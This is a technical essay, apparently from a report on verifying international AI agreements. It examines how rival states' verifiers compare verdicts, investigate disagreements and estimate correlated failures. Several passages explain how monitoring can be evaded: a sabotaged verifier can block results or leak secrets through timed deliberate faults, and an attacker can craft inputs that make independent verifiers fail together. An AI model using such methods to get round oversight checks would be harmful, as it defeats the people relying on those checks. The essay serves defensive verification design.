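Each comparator protects only its owner, so neither rival has to trust the other's. If the inspected party's comparator fails, that party's secrets may leak, but the comparator still can't forge the inspecting party's code. Splitting a signing key among the parties, as in Myst, could replace the separate codes with one signature that anyone can check. The gate would still be needed, because a leaked secret is just as useful without a valid signature.

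The drawback is that the inspected party can block any result and blame a fault. A unanimous rule already allows this, but the inspecting party can't tell from outside whether a verifier disagreed or the re-emitter stopped working. The verifiers should therefore keep copies of all the verdicts in the room for investigators.

### TrustGuard's sentry

Besides comparing verdicts, a gate can check the output itself. *Architectural Support for Containment-based Security* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) describes TrustGuard, in which a small trusted chip called the sentry sits between an untrusted computer and the outside world. The sentry lets data out only if it is the correct result of running approved software.

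The sentry checks the processor's work one instruction at a time. The processor runs the program and reports the result of each instruction, and the sentry repeats the arithmetic. If the processor reports that 1,000 × 3 is 4,000, the sentry finds the error and blocks the output. Checking is easier than running the program because the processor has already done the planning. The sentry can also start checking one instruction before it finishes the previous one. If the second instruction uses the result of the first, the sentry can use the reported result for now and check both at once. This lets a slow chip keep up with a faster one.

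The computer's memory is also untrusted. The sentry labels each block of data with a keyed hash that covers its contents, its address and a version number. If the processor changes the data, moves it or substitutes an old copy, the hash no longer matches. Outgoing data waits in a buffer until all the checks it depends on are complete.

Zhang and colleagues built a prototype of the sentry on a programmable chip to measure its complexity. It took 3,543 lines of hardware description code, compared with 7,270 for a simple open-source processor and between 15,450 and 22,827 for three faster ones. In simulations with the sentry running at half the processor's clock speed, the processor lost about 15% of its performance and the whole system used 41% more energy. The sentry itself accounted for less than half of that increase, while a second full processor would have at least doubled the energy use.

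*TrustGuard* (Ghosh, 2017) also simulated twelve kinds of attack, including false arithmetic, inserted and skipped instructions, old data put back into memory, and an unapproved program trying to send data out. The sentry caught all twelve. These results support the basic design, but its designers wrote the attacks and assumed in every case that the sentry was honest. The design also excludes several threats that matter to a treaty. It doesn't stop side channels or leaks through deliberate failures, keep a sabotaged computer running, or detect flaws in the approved software.

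A single sentry would be a poor way to control what passes between rival states because they would all have to trust it. Even at 3,543 lines, it is far more complicated than a comparator for a few bits. It also holds a secret key, and anyone who stole the key could make altered memory look genuine. Cankaya cites TrustGuard as a precedent for letting a small device control what a complex one releases, but avoids relying on a secret key by giving every verifier its own memory.

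The idea is more useful inside one party's verifier. A state that can't build a fast processor it fully trusts could build a sentry to check a commercial processor. TrustGuard handles only single-core processors, however, so it could guard the software that reads files and assembles the verdict, but not the replay of a large model on an AI accelerator.

### Committing to verdicts before comparing them

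However the parties compare verdicts, the order in which the verifiers reveal them matters, because a verifier that sees the others' verdicts first can copy them. If the third party's device malfunctioned, it could repeat the others' answers for months, and the parties would think they had three checks when they had two. When the other two verifiers disagreed, a sabotaged device could side with one to throw suspicion on the other. Cankaya withholds the claimed answer from the accelerators, also to prevent copying.

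The verifiers can prevent copying with the same method that the gateway uses for its random numbers. If verifier i reaches verdict vᵢ, the exchange works as follows:

1. It picks a long random number rᵢ and sends the others the hash of (i, audit number, vᵢ, rᵢ).
2. Once all the hashes have arrived, every verifier reveals its verdict and its random number.
3. Each verifier recomputes the others' hashes, and the comparators accept only verdicts that match.

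The random number is necessary because there may be only two possible verdicts. Without it, a verifier could hash both and see which one its neighbour had sent. Including each verifier's own number stops one verifier from copying another's hash and later copying what the other reveals. The audit number stops a verifier from reusing an old message.

A verifier can still wait for the others to reveal their verdicts and then withhold its own, which blocks the result even though it can't change its answer. Everyone in the room can see which device failed to respond, so if there is a deadline, missing it is recorded as a fault.

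The random numbers also create a small risk, because a rigged verifier could choose one that encodes part of a secret. The numbers should therefore stay in the room with the hashes. If investigators might later take the logs outside, each verifier could commit to its random numbers before it receives any confidential records, when it has no secrets to encode.

Commitments do not expose a verifier that always answers "pass". If nearly every audit finds no violation, such a device will almost always agree with the others. The verifiers could therefore also commit to evidence of their work, such as a hash of an internal value from the replay. The inspected party's record should not contain this value, or a device could copy it without doing the replay, and a different value should be used in each audit. Honest verifiers would produce the same hash only if they could replay the model exactly.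 The comparators would check these hashes inside the room and release only the verdict.

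## Investigating a disagreement

Cankaya calls for an investigation when the verifiers do not return an agreed pass, but does not define one, treating its content as a partly political question outside the paper's scope. The paper explains that the question is hard because a failed check does not show whether the cause was an attempt to cheat, a cosmic ray that flipped one bit, or screening software that misjudged an unusual case. If the parties treat every technical fault as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement, but if they always accept "malfunction" as an answer, a cheater can use it as an excuse. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on a procedure that discloses more at each step and ends in a finding of either technical error or malice.

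### Three events with different causes

Cankaya's design has three events that end an audit early, and they point to different suspects.

| Event | Possible innocent causes | Possible deliberate causes | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A record is missing or does not match its commitment | Damaged storage, a lost file | The inspected party deleted or altered the record | Nowhere: the inspected party has failed the check |
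| The verifiers agree that the replay does not give the recorded output | A faulty chip in the data centre, a mistake in the log, a bug in a shared emulator | An undeclared model, hidden requests in a batch, false settings | The data centre |
| The verifiers contradict one another | A bit flip, a bug in one verifier, a borderline case | Sabotage of a verifier, or a fault that its owner programmed | The verifiers |

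Failing the inspected party for a bad record is reasonable because disks seldom corrupt data. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a study at CERN, the European physics laboratory, that found 128 megabytes of permanent corruption and about 500 errors in about 97 petabytes of data written over six months. At that rate, an audit of 10,000 records a day would find a damaged one at most once every few decades, and keeping a second copy would make that even rarer. The inspected party also recomputes each hash when it arrives, so it would notice a mistake by the network tap immediately. If the agreement required it to report such mistakes within a day, it could not blame the tap months later.

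Silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip returns a wrong result without any error message, is a more plausible excuse. According to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026), it caused 1.4% of the unexpected interruptions when Meta trained Llama 3, and it appeared every week or two when Google trained Gemini. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 chips, so silent data corruption caused about six of them.

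Faults of this kind should leave a pattern, because the evidence in Cankaya's design ties each piece of work to the hardware that did it. Suppose one of a data centre's 25,000 servers gets every request wrong. An audit of 10,000 random requests a day would check one of that server's answers every two or three days, and every mismatch would trace back to that server. Undeclared work would probably run on more servers, unless the inspected party confined it to one it had already declared faulty. To prevent that, the parties could take any server with repeated mismatches out of service and keep it for inspection.

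### How many disagreements happen by accident

Contradictory verdicts are harder to interpret. Suppose the verifiers carry out 10,000 checks a day and each of the three is wrong once in 100,000 checks. The expected number of accidental disagreements is

10,000 × 3 × 1/100,000 = 0.3 per day

or about 110 a year. An honest system would therefore produce a disagreement roughly every three days.

Nobody knows the real error rate, because nobody has run such a system, but one related measurement is much higher than the assumed rate. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes a detector for silent data corruption during training that raised one false alarm in 1,628 clean steps on two small models. Three verifiers with that error rate would disagree about 18 times a day. The detector looks for suspicious values rather than comparing two exact results as a verifier does, but its false alarm rate is still a reason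 not to assume a low rate without evidence.

The parties would have to measure each verifier's error rate before relying on it. By the 3/n rule for random sampling, a verifier would need about 300,000 checks without a mistake to support a claimed error rate of at most one in 100,000. At 10,000 checks a day, that would take a month. Testing on records with known answers would also show which kinds of record cause mistakes, and Cankaya says the parties need to learn this before deployment.

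### How much one disagreement proves

The covert influence campaign in the earlier example uses 10,000 of a data centre's 17 billion daily requests. An audit of 10,000 requests a day would pick one of the campaign's requests about twice a year. If the inspected party makes its own verifier return a pass each time, so that the others cannot release a fail, the campaign adds about two deliberate disagreements a year to the 110 accidental ones.

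Bayes' rule shows how much one disagreement should change the inspecting party's mind. If C means that the campaign exists, H that the inspected party is honest, and D that the verifiers disagree on a given check, then

P(C | D) = P(D | C) × P(C) / [P(D | C) × P(C) + P(D | H) × P(H)]

Suppose the inspecting party starts with a 10% suspicion that the campaign exists. Checks end in disagreement with probability 0.003% if the other party is honest and 0.00306% if the campaign exists. By the formula, a disagreement raises the suspicion from 10% to 10.2%, so it is almost worthless as evidence.

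Running the same check again helps distinguish a random error from cheating. A random error will almost certainly not recur, whereas a cheat has to block the result every time to keep the failure hidden. Two random disagreements on the same record would happen about once in 300 years. If the verifiers disagree again, the inspecting party's suspicion of cheating should rise to about 99%.

That figure assumes that all accidental disagreements are random, but those caused by software bugs are not. A bug that misreads an unusual record will misread it every time. If just 1% of accidental disagreements come from bugs, an honest system will produce about one persistent disagreement a year, and the probability of compromise when a disagreement persists after a rerun is only about 25%. A rerun is therefore a good way to rule out compromise but a poor way to prove it. To learn more, investigators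 have to find the step where the verifiers' calculations first differ.

### Finding the first wrong step

Refereed delegation is a method for investigating a disagreement. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) presents a version for a client with a weak computer who gives the same job to several cloud servers. If the servers return different results, the client acts as referee and can identify the correct one, provided that at least one server is honest. The method relies on the fact that two computations that start from the same point and end differently must have a first step at which they differ.

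Suppose verifiers A and B disagree about the result of a million steps. The search works as follows:

1. Each sends the referee a hash of the complete state of its computation after step 500,000.
2. If the hashes match, the first difference must be in the second half. If they do not, it must be in the first half.
3. The verifiers repeat this with the half that contains the difference.

After 20 rounds only one step is left, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A and B agree on that step's input but disagree on its output, so the referee carries out the step to see which of them is wrong. Canetti and colleagues built a prototype for ordinary Windows programs and found it practical on commercial clouds.

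Verde, the system in which Arun and colleagues use their RepOps library, adapts the method to AI models. While training a model, each party saves a limited number of checkpoints, and in a dispute it sends the referee the hashes of all its checkpoints at once. The parties then rerun only the stretch in which the first difference appears, with finer checkpoints. With 100 checkpoints per round, finding the first difference in a million steps takes three rounds, compared with 20 by halving.

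Once a single training step is left, each party lists the hashes of everything that went into and came out of each operation in that step, such as a matrix multiplication. The referee finds the first operation for which the lists differ and looks at the kind of difference:

- **The operation itself.** The referee checks which version matches the agreed model.
- **An input.** The referee asks for proof that the input came from the last agreed checkpoint or from an earlier operation. Only an honest party can supply it.
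- **The output.** The referee repeats the operation.

The referee runs part of the model only when an output is disputed, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing that the whole model needs. The parties do more work than the referee, since with 20 checkpoints at a time they must rerun just over 5% of the training and, for a model with 8 billion parameters, store a few hundred gigabytes. Using 100 checkpoints reduces the rerun to about 1% but increases storage to a few terabytes.

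The guarantee fails if every party is dishonest. The referee will expose all but one of them and then accept the remaining party's wrong result. This matters less between rivals, because each trusts its own verifier and so believes that at least one is honest.

The referee is a bigger problem, since both sides would have to trust it. Each side could avoid this by acting as its own referee. Splitters can show the same hashes to every party's controller, and the final operation is small enough for each controller to repeat. Arun and colleagues also point out that the parties can break an operation into smaller ones and continue the search. Replaying a 6,000-token request on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token takes about 600 trillion multiplications, so 50 rounds of halving would isolate a single multiplication. Anyone could check it by hand, and publishing it would reveal only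 a few dozen bits of secret data. The inspected party would still want to limit how often these results were published, since its rival could provoke disputes to collect more data.

Verde works only if honest parties get identical results. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that allows for rounding differences. In each round, the party disputing the result (the challenger) compares the differences with limits measured beforehand on four types of Nvidia card, and picks the first part of the model where they exceed those limits. In tests on four models, halving the disputed computation each round took 11 to 13 rounds. For one of the models, splitting the computation into 12 parts each round reduced this to about three. With halving, the challenger did 0.39 to 1.24 times the work of one run of the model, and the system never raised a dispute against an honest party.

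TAO's last step, judging the final operation, suits rival states less well. The quick method checks whether the difference is within the worst-case rounding error, but up to 2.4% of the attacks that Yao and colleagues tried on an 8-billion-parameter model passed this check. None passed the tighter measured limits, but applying those requires a committee with an honest majority. With three verifiers, such a committee would again let the third party's device decide.

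Refereed delegation can show which verifier made a mistake, but not whether a bit flip or a saboteur caused it. It also works only if the verifiers run the same computation, as they do when they replay the same model exactly. If they instead screen conversations with different programs to avoid sharing bugs, one program may flag a conversation that another clears even though both ran correctly, and people will then have to judge the conversation.

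### Faults that carry messages

A verifier can also fail on purpose. Blocking a result is one reason to do so, and sending a message is another.

The second danger is an old problem with smartcards. Attackers can sometimes learn a card's secret key by disturbing the card while it calculates and studying its wrong answers. Some researchers therefore suggested that cards should check each answer before sending it. Yen and Joye (2000), in *Checking before output may not be enough against fault-based cryptanalysis*, showed that an attacker can still learn bits of the key from whether the card gives a correct answer. For example, an attacker might disturb a value that affects the answer only if a certain bit of the key is 1. If the answer is still correct, that bit must be 0.

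In the auditing environment, the device itself could be the attacker, leaking data through deliberate faults. Cankaya's figure of one bit per deliberate fault is too low if faults are rare and outsiders can see which check failed. The position of a single fault among 10,000 checks carries log₂ 10,000, or about 13 bits. Twenty such faults could leak a 256-bit encryption key.

Cankaya and colleagues propose two remedies for a similar channel in the data centre, where the inspected party could send messages by faking hardware failures. Auditors can screen the records for suspicious failure rates, and the gateway can insert fake failures at random so that outsiders cannot tell which failures carry a message. Inserting fake faults among the verifiers would hide their messages too, but each fake fault would mean one fewer check.

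### Setting a fault budget

Cankaya proposes a limit on faults but doesn't give a number for it or say how much leakage from failures and retries is acceptable. The base rates above give a starting point. At one error in 100,000 checks, each verifier would cause about 37 disagreements in an average year. The limit has to be higher than that, because an honest verifier will exceed its average in some years by chance. It would exceed a limit of 51 in fewer than one year in a hundred.

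The inspecting party could cheat within that allowance by building a verifier that almost never errs by accident and using all 51 faults to send messages. At 13 bits each, the faults would carry almost 680 bits a year, and the choice of days would add about 200 more, enough in total for three encryption keys.

The parties can shrink this channel by hiding temporary faults. If the verifiers disagree, they could rerun the check inside the room without telling anyone outside. The room would send out one verdict for each day, always at the same time, so that a rerun would cause no visible delay. Outsiders would see only persistent disagreements, each as a day with no result. If accidents cause about one such day a year, the parties could set the limit at four a year. Choosing which four days to block would carry about 29 bits, compared with nearly 900 before.

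Even 29 bits may be more than the inspected party will accept, since Cankaya warns that leaks of less than ten bits could matter here. A budget is also unsuitable for dealing with blocking, because the influence campaign needs to block only two results a year, and a rule that excused four would excuse both. The parties should therefore use the budget only to decide when to start distrusting a device, and should keep each blocked check open until they have a result or an explanation.

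### From a rerun to an inspection

Nuclear inspectors have rehearsed how to explain an anomaly. Cliff, Elbahtimy and Persbo's *Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* describes a 2009 exercise in which a British team monitored the dismantlement of a mock warhead at a Norwegian site. Someone disturbed several seals, and the scenario's fictional camera footage showed that an unbriefed employee had pulled on a door. The inspectors had insisted on two lines of defence at every point so that, if one failed, they could use the other to "investigate and recover the situation".

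The footage settled the matter because it came from a separate system that was already running when the seals were disturbed. Verifiers would need similar records, such as camera footage of the auditing environment, power readings from each device, and logs of intermediate hashes. However, the exercise was an easy test because neither team tried to cheat. It also showed how easily people depart from procedures. The hosts were supposed to take all the measurements, but after a misunderstanding the inspectors took them, and the hosts sometimes left the inspectors alone with the containers.

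A procedure for contradictory verdicts could combine these lessons with the technical methods above:

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Every verifier saves its verdict, settings and intermediate hashes, and the inspected party keeps the record.
2. **Repeat the check.** The verifiers rerun it, first on the same hardware and then on spares. This clears up nearly all random errors.
3. **Find the first wrong step.** Refereed delegation identifies the device that made the mistake.
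4. **Examine the device.** Its owner can't take it home, because it has held the inspected party's secrets. The parties examine it in the room and send an identical, unused spare to a laboratory.
5. **Widen the sample.** The verifiers check more work from the same servers and the same period.
6. **Send inspectors.** They compare the chips, wiring and logs with what the inspected party declared, and interview staff.
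7. **Report a finding.** The investigators record a technical error, a violation or an unresolved case. In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors gave their report to the hosts for comment.

If the verifiers all agree that a replay does not match, investigators can skip the third and fourth steps and go straight to the data centre's own records and servers.

The later steps rely less on new technology. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical inspections can often replace technical methods that are not ready, and that interviews and whistleblower programmes are likely to be effective and have strong precedents. But each step reveals more to the inspecting party, which gives that party a reason to provoke disputes and the inspected party a reason to stall. Fixed triggers would help with provoked disputes, and deadlines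 would help with stalling. For example, inspectors might enter only if a rerun on spare hardware has not resolved the disagreement, and the inspected party might fail the check if it has not let them in within a week.

An investigation cannot begin until the inspecting party learns that something is wrong. Cankaya leaves open the problem of how to alert that party. A missing verdict could serve as a crude alarm, but it would not reveal the cause, so the inspecting party would not know where to start looking.

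## Estimating how often verifiers fail together

If all the verifiers make the same mistake, they agree on a wrong verdict, and no disagreement alerts the parties to investigate. The one-in-a-million chance of a wrong verdict from three unanimous verifiers, calculated earlier, holds only if they fail independently. Software engineers have studied that assumption since the 1980s, when they began using separately written versions of the same program in aircraft and on railways, a practice called N-version programming.

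### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, to separately write the same program for an imaginary anti-missile system. The program tested up to 100 radar points against 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fitted inside a given circle. It output 241 yes-or-no values, including whether to launch an interceptor.

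Knight and Leveson tried to rule out trivial causes of shared mistakes. They told the students not to discuss the project and used a specification that an earlier experiment had already debugged. They also supplied a function for comparing numbers, so that rounding would not create false differences. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before they accepted it. Each program got different tests, because a common set might have filtered out common mistakes.

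They then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a trusted reference program. They counted a failure if any of the 241 values was wrong or the program crashed. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, the average was about 700 failures in a million, and the worst program failed 9,656 times, or just under 1%. But at least two programs failed on the same input in 1,255 cases.

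| Programs that failed on the same input | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 551 |
| 3 | 343 |
| 4 | 242 |
| 5 | 73 |
| 6 | 32 |
| 7 | 12 |
| 8 | 2 |

To see how many joint failures chance would produce, let pᵢ be the failure rate of program i. If the programs fail independently, the chance that none fails on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇)

P₁, the chance that exactly one fails, follows in the same way, and the chance that two or more fail is 1 − P₀ − P₁. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* works this out as about 127 inputs in a million, a tenth of the actual number. The gap is about 100 standard deviations:

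z = (1,255 − 127) / √127 ≈ 100

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs, and about half of them involved two or more programs. One fault concerned three points on a straight line. The angle at a point is 180 degrees if the point lies between the other two and zero if it lies at an end, but more than one programmer checked only one of these cases. The mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Programs written far apart also failed together, as one from Virginia and one from Irvine did 325 times.

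The table also shows how much extra programs helped. Two programs picked at random would both fail on about 13 inputs in a million, and three would all fail on about 1.1. The second program cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 54, and the third by another factor of 12. If the programs had failed independently, the second alone would have cut it by a factor of about 1,900.

### The dispute over the result

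Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and three of his former students criticised the experiment for years. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

The critics described the programs as casual classroom work and the 200 acceptance tests as inadequate. Knight and Leveson replied that the students had tested their own programs before submitting them, and that the acceptance tests only decided which programs entered the experiment. The programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in one of the critics' own experiments, although Knight and Leveson conceded that the inputs in the critics' experiment may have been unusually hard. The critics had also used students. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, faults in a program by someone with more than ten years of professional experience caused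 failures that correlated with those of a program by a student with no professional experience.

The critics also pointed to a later project at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. Among the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson answered that a vote compares outputs, and that seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of their own programs had caused failures on the same inputs. They found no evidence in the published papers that the Los Angeles researchers had tested for independence. The critics noted that the Los Angeles specification was 64 pages long and the 1986 one only six. But the longer document prescribed algorithms and data structures, which left the programmers less room to differ.

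Mark Joseph, one of the former students, argued that a voting system gives a wrong result only if several versions make similar errors, so versions that fail in different ways should not count. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. That is true of an aircraft, but verifiers that make different errors only block the result, so Joseph's objection matters more for them. Counting every joint failure would therefore exaggerate the danger for a verdict such as a list of suspect records, but not for a pass-or-fail verdict, which has only one wrong answer that two mistaken verifiers will both give.

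Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, gives another reason for caution. The launch program combines many conditions with a logical "or", which gives "yes" if any of them is true. A mistake in one condition affects the output only when all the others are false. That happens on the same inputs in every version, so even unrelated mistakes tend to appear together. If the correct output is "no" with probability P₀, this effect multiplies the rate of joint failures by about 1/P₀. Bishop thinks the launch program could be something of a worst case. A verifier that rejects a record if any of several tests fails has the same structure, but nearly all ordinary records pass, so P₀ is close to 1 and the effect should be small.

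Knight and Leveson concluded only that independence did not hold for this program. They did not know whether the same would be true of others.

### Later experiments with human programmers

In a larger experiment that NASA sponsored, teams at four universities wrote 20 versions of a navigation program that estimates an aircraft's acceleration from eight sensors, some of which may be broken. In more than 900,000 tests, as many as eight versions failed on the same input, and according to Knight and Leveson, the NASA group also rejected the assumption that versions fail independently. Estimates of how much voting helped differ widely. Bishop reports that a majority vote among three versions cut the failure rate only by a factor of about four compared with a single version. Cai, Lyu and Vouk (2005) used a statistical model in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*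 and estimated an improvement of 80 to 330 times.

Cai and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 34 teams of students in Hong Kong and a corrected specification. In 100,000 random tests, 30 of the 34 programs never failed. The other four failed 4,731 times in total, but only 57 inputs made two programs fail at once, and none made three fail.

That is close to the roughly 63 joint failures expected by chance, but pairs of programs differed widely. Programs 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, three times as often as expected by chance. Programs 22 and 29 would have failed together about 17 times by chance but never did, because program 29 failed only in exceptional states of the system, such as when many sensors were broken, while program 22 failed mostly in ordinary ones.

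The improvement from voting was smaller than Cai and colleagues first calculated. They estimated that three programs were about 15,000 times as reliable as one, but they counted each joint failure in only one group of three. Each pair of programs belongs to 32 such groups, so the improvement was about 460 times. That is still far more than the improvement of less than 20 times for the 1986 programs, which failed about 700 times in a million individually and about 40 times in a million when three of them voted.

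The experiments Bishop reviews suggest that a better specification was one of the main reasons for improvements like this. In a German experiment with a reactor shutdown program, the specification caused 12 of the 104 faults found, but 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing had removed most of the individual mistakes but left most of the shared ones. Verifiers are likely to go through the same process, so by the time they are reliable enough to use, a large share of their remaining faults may come from the documents that all the parties worked from.

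### Programs written by AI models

AI models have made it cheap to write many versions of the same program, so the parties could give each verifier its own version of the software. Three studies from 2026 tested whether such versions fail independently.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the same specification. They asked 23 models from several companies to write one version each in Python, Rust and Pascal. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. On a million random inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed, and the worst failed 10,469 times. The programs had 429 joint failures, compared with about 115 expected by chance.

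Of the 210 pairs that can be formed from the 21 programs with failures, 121 failed on exactly the same inputs. This is possible only if 16 of the programs shared one set of failures. Two conditions in the specification caused most of the failures. Both test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. The answer depends on the smallest circle that encloses the points, but many programs instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Changing the programming language did not prevent the mistake, since 81 of the 121 matching pairs consisted of programs written in different languages.

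Voting still helped, but only about threefold. The average program failed 387 times in a million, and the average group of three, with a majority vote, failed 131 times. The AI-written programs were better than the students' programs individually but worse in groups of three, because so many of the AI-written ones made the same mistake.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, covered far more tasks. Twelve models wrote solutions to 224 programming contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. The study discarded programs that failed three basic tests and simulated voting among the rest. Voting among three versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.90, and voting among five raised it to 0.91. These gains were only 43% and 44% of what independent failures would have allowed.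 When all the versions came from the same model, those shares fell to 27% and 24%. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

Most of the twelve models were small or are now old. Better models might share fewer failures, since the stronger ones in the study had fewer failures in common with other models. However, programs written by the same strong model still tended to fail together.

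The third study shows how a shared definition can make an otherwise careful check miss errors. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (Rovai, 2026) describes software that compared two public satellite catalogues. It calculated seven totals in two ways, once in Python from the original files and once with database queries, and stopped if the two results for any total differed. All seven matched, but three were wrong. The worst was the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other did not. Both methods gave 932, while Rovai's best later estimate was 220. Both imported the same list of status codes, and the rule for reading it treated every unlisted code as "in orbit". "Docked" was not on the list, so both methods counted docked spacecraft as in orbit, although a spacecraft that docks may later land.

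Rovai then showed the faulty code to three Claude models and asked for a second way to calculate that total. Some prompts asked for an independent method, some forbade sharing code, and some included the catalogue's definitions of the codes. Of 75 attempts, 72 gave 932 again, including 29 of the 30 with the definitions. Only one attempt would have exposed the mistake, because the model added a test that stopped the program when it met an unknown code.

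The experiment is small and covers a single error, but rival verifiers could easily make a similar error because they would all use the same list of approved models and the same written definition of a banned use. If a party asked an AI model to write its verifier and showed it another party's code, the model might just translate that code. To avoid this, each party could give the model only the treaty text and the file formats.

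### Why hard inputs make versions fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explain how programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail together. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Let θ(x) be the proportion of all the versions that programmers might write that would fail on input x. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

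P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term is the result for independent failures. The second is zero only if every input that can occur is equally hard. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though nobody copied anything. When one version fails, the input is probably hard, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

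A small variance can have a large effect. Suppose 0.1% of inputs defeat each version half the time, and the rest defeat none. Each version then fails on 0.05% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0005² of inputs, or one in four million. In fact they fail together on

0.001 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.00025

or 2.5 in 10,000, which is a thousand times as often. A third verifier reduces this only by half, to 1.25 in 10,000.

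Adding versions can make failure more likely under a majority rule, but not under a unanimity rule. If 60% of all possible versions fail on an input, a single version has a 60% chance of failing on it, while a majority of three has a 64.8% chance.

### Versions built by different methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the versions come from the same pool of programmers, so the same inputs are hard for all of them. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to versions built by different methods, each with its own hard inputs. If θ_A and θ_B describe the two methods, then

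P(both fail) = (mean of θ_A) × (mean of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

The covariance measures the extent to which the same inputs are hard for both versions. Unlike a variance, it can be negative. If it is, the versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

Suppose that in the example above, each method has its own 0.1% of hard inputs and only a tenth of these are hard for both. The joint failure rate falls from 2.5 in 10,000, the rate for two versions built by the same method, to 0.25 in 10,000. That is still a hundred times the rate if the versions failed independently. If the methods had no hard inputs in common, the versions would never fail together.

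Programs 22 and 29 in the Hong Kong experiment came close to that ideal by accident. Bishop describes another case, from a project in which teams in three countries wrote a reactor protection program. Some faults in one version could only turn a correct 0 into a 1, and the matching faults in another could only turn a 1 into a 0, so the two versions could never both be wrong at once. Verifiers could use the same effect. If one errs only by passing violations and another only by failing honest records, they can never agree on a wrong verdict, though their disagreements may often block a verdict.

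This result is the main theoretical reason to combine replay with zero-knowledge proofs instead of writing the replay software twice. Two replay programs are likely to fail on the same unusual rounding or batch settings, while a proof checker probably fails on different cases.

### The beta-factor model

Safety engineers often use a simpler model, which came from the nuclear industry. It divides each device's failure probability q into a part that strikes one device at a time and a part, β, that strikes all of them at once. With n verifiers,

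P(all fail) ≈ β × q + [(1 − β) × q]ⁿ

The table compares independent failures with a β of one tenth, for verifiers that each fail 1% of the time.

| Verifiers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 0.108% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 0.10007% |
| 4 | 0.000001% | 0.1000007% |

Three verifiers fail together about 0.1% of the time, a thousand times more often than independent ones would. Adding a fourth would barely lower that rate, but halving β would cut it almost exactly in half. The parties would therefore gain more by removing something the verifiers share, such as an accelerator chip, than by adding another verifier.

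The model assumes that a shared cause affects every device, which fits a chip or screening program that all the verifiers use but fits separately written software less well. In the 1986 experiment, most shared mistakes affected only a few of the 27 programs, so adding a third program still reduced joint failures by a factor of 12.

Choosing a value for β is also hard. In the 1986 data, when one program failed, a randomly chosen second program also failed about 2% of the time, compared with 50% in the example with hard inputs. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. By the 3/n rule, showing that three verifiers fail together less than once in a million checks takes three million tests without a joint failure, or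 300 days at 10,000 tests a day. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take more than 800 years at the same pace.

*N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* summarises a 2001 article in which Lui Sha argued that, with limited time and money, one carefully made program almost always beats three versions that vote. Rival states can't follow this advice, because they need separate verifiers even if these don't improve reliability. But each state could apply it to its own verifier by making one sound device instead of two weaker ones.

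### Why an attacker changes the question

All these failure rates are averages over ordinary inputs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, stress that a program's reliability depends on the environment it runs in. Eckhardt and Lee's formula likewise assumes that inputs arrive at random, but an attacker chooses them.

In the worked example, the two verifiers that a cheating state does not already control would both fail on 2.5 of every 10,000 random inputs. An attacker who sends only hard inputs will defeat both a quarter of the time. If the attacker can first test inputs on a replica, which Cankaya considers possible, finding one that always works takes about four attempts on average.

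For the AI-written programs, a random input defeats the majority in a random group of three about 0.013% of the time. This average can be misleading, because 5,452 of the 17,296 possible groups, or 32%, had at least one such input among the million that Ron and colleagues tried. The 32% is more relevant to an attacker. Under unanimity, the attacker needs an input that defeats both foreign verifiers. At least 154 of the 1,128 possible pairs of programs, or 14%, had such an input.

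These numbers come from random inputs, and an attacker can search more cleverly for inputs that make verifiers fail together. If the rivals share their verifiers' source code so that each can check what the others run, the inspected party can look for weaknesses in it directly. It also writes the manifest and the replay settings, so it controls much of what the verifiers read. It could start by trying unusual values. Nogueira and colleagues found that 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest input that a problem allows.

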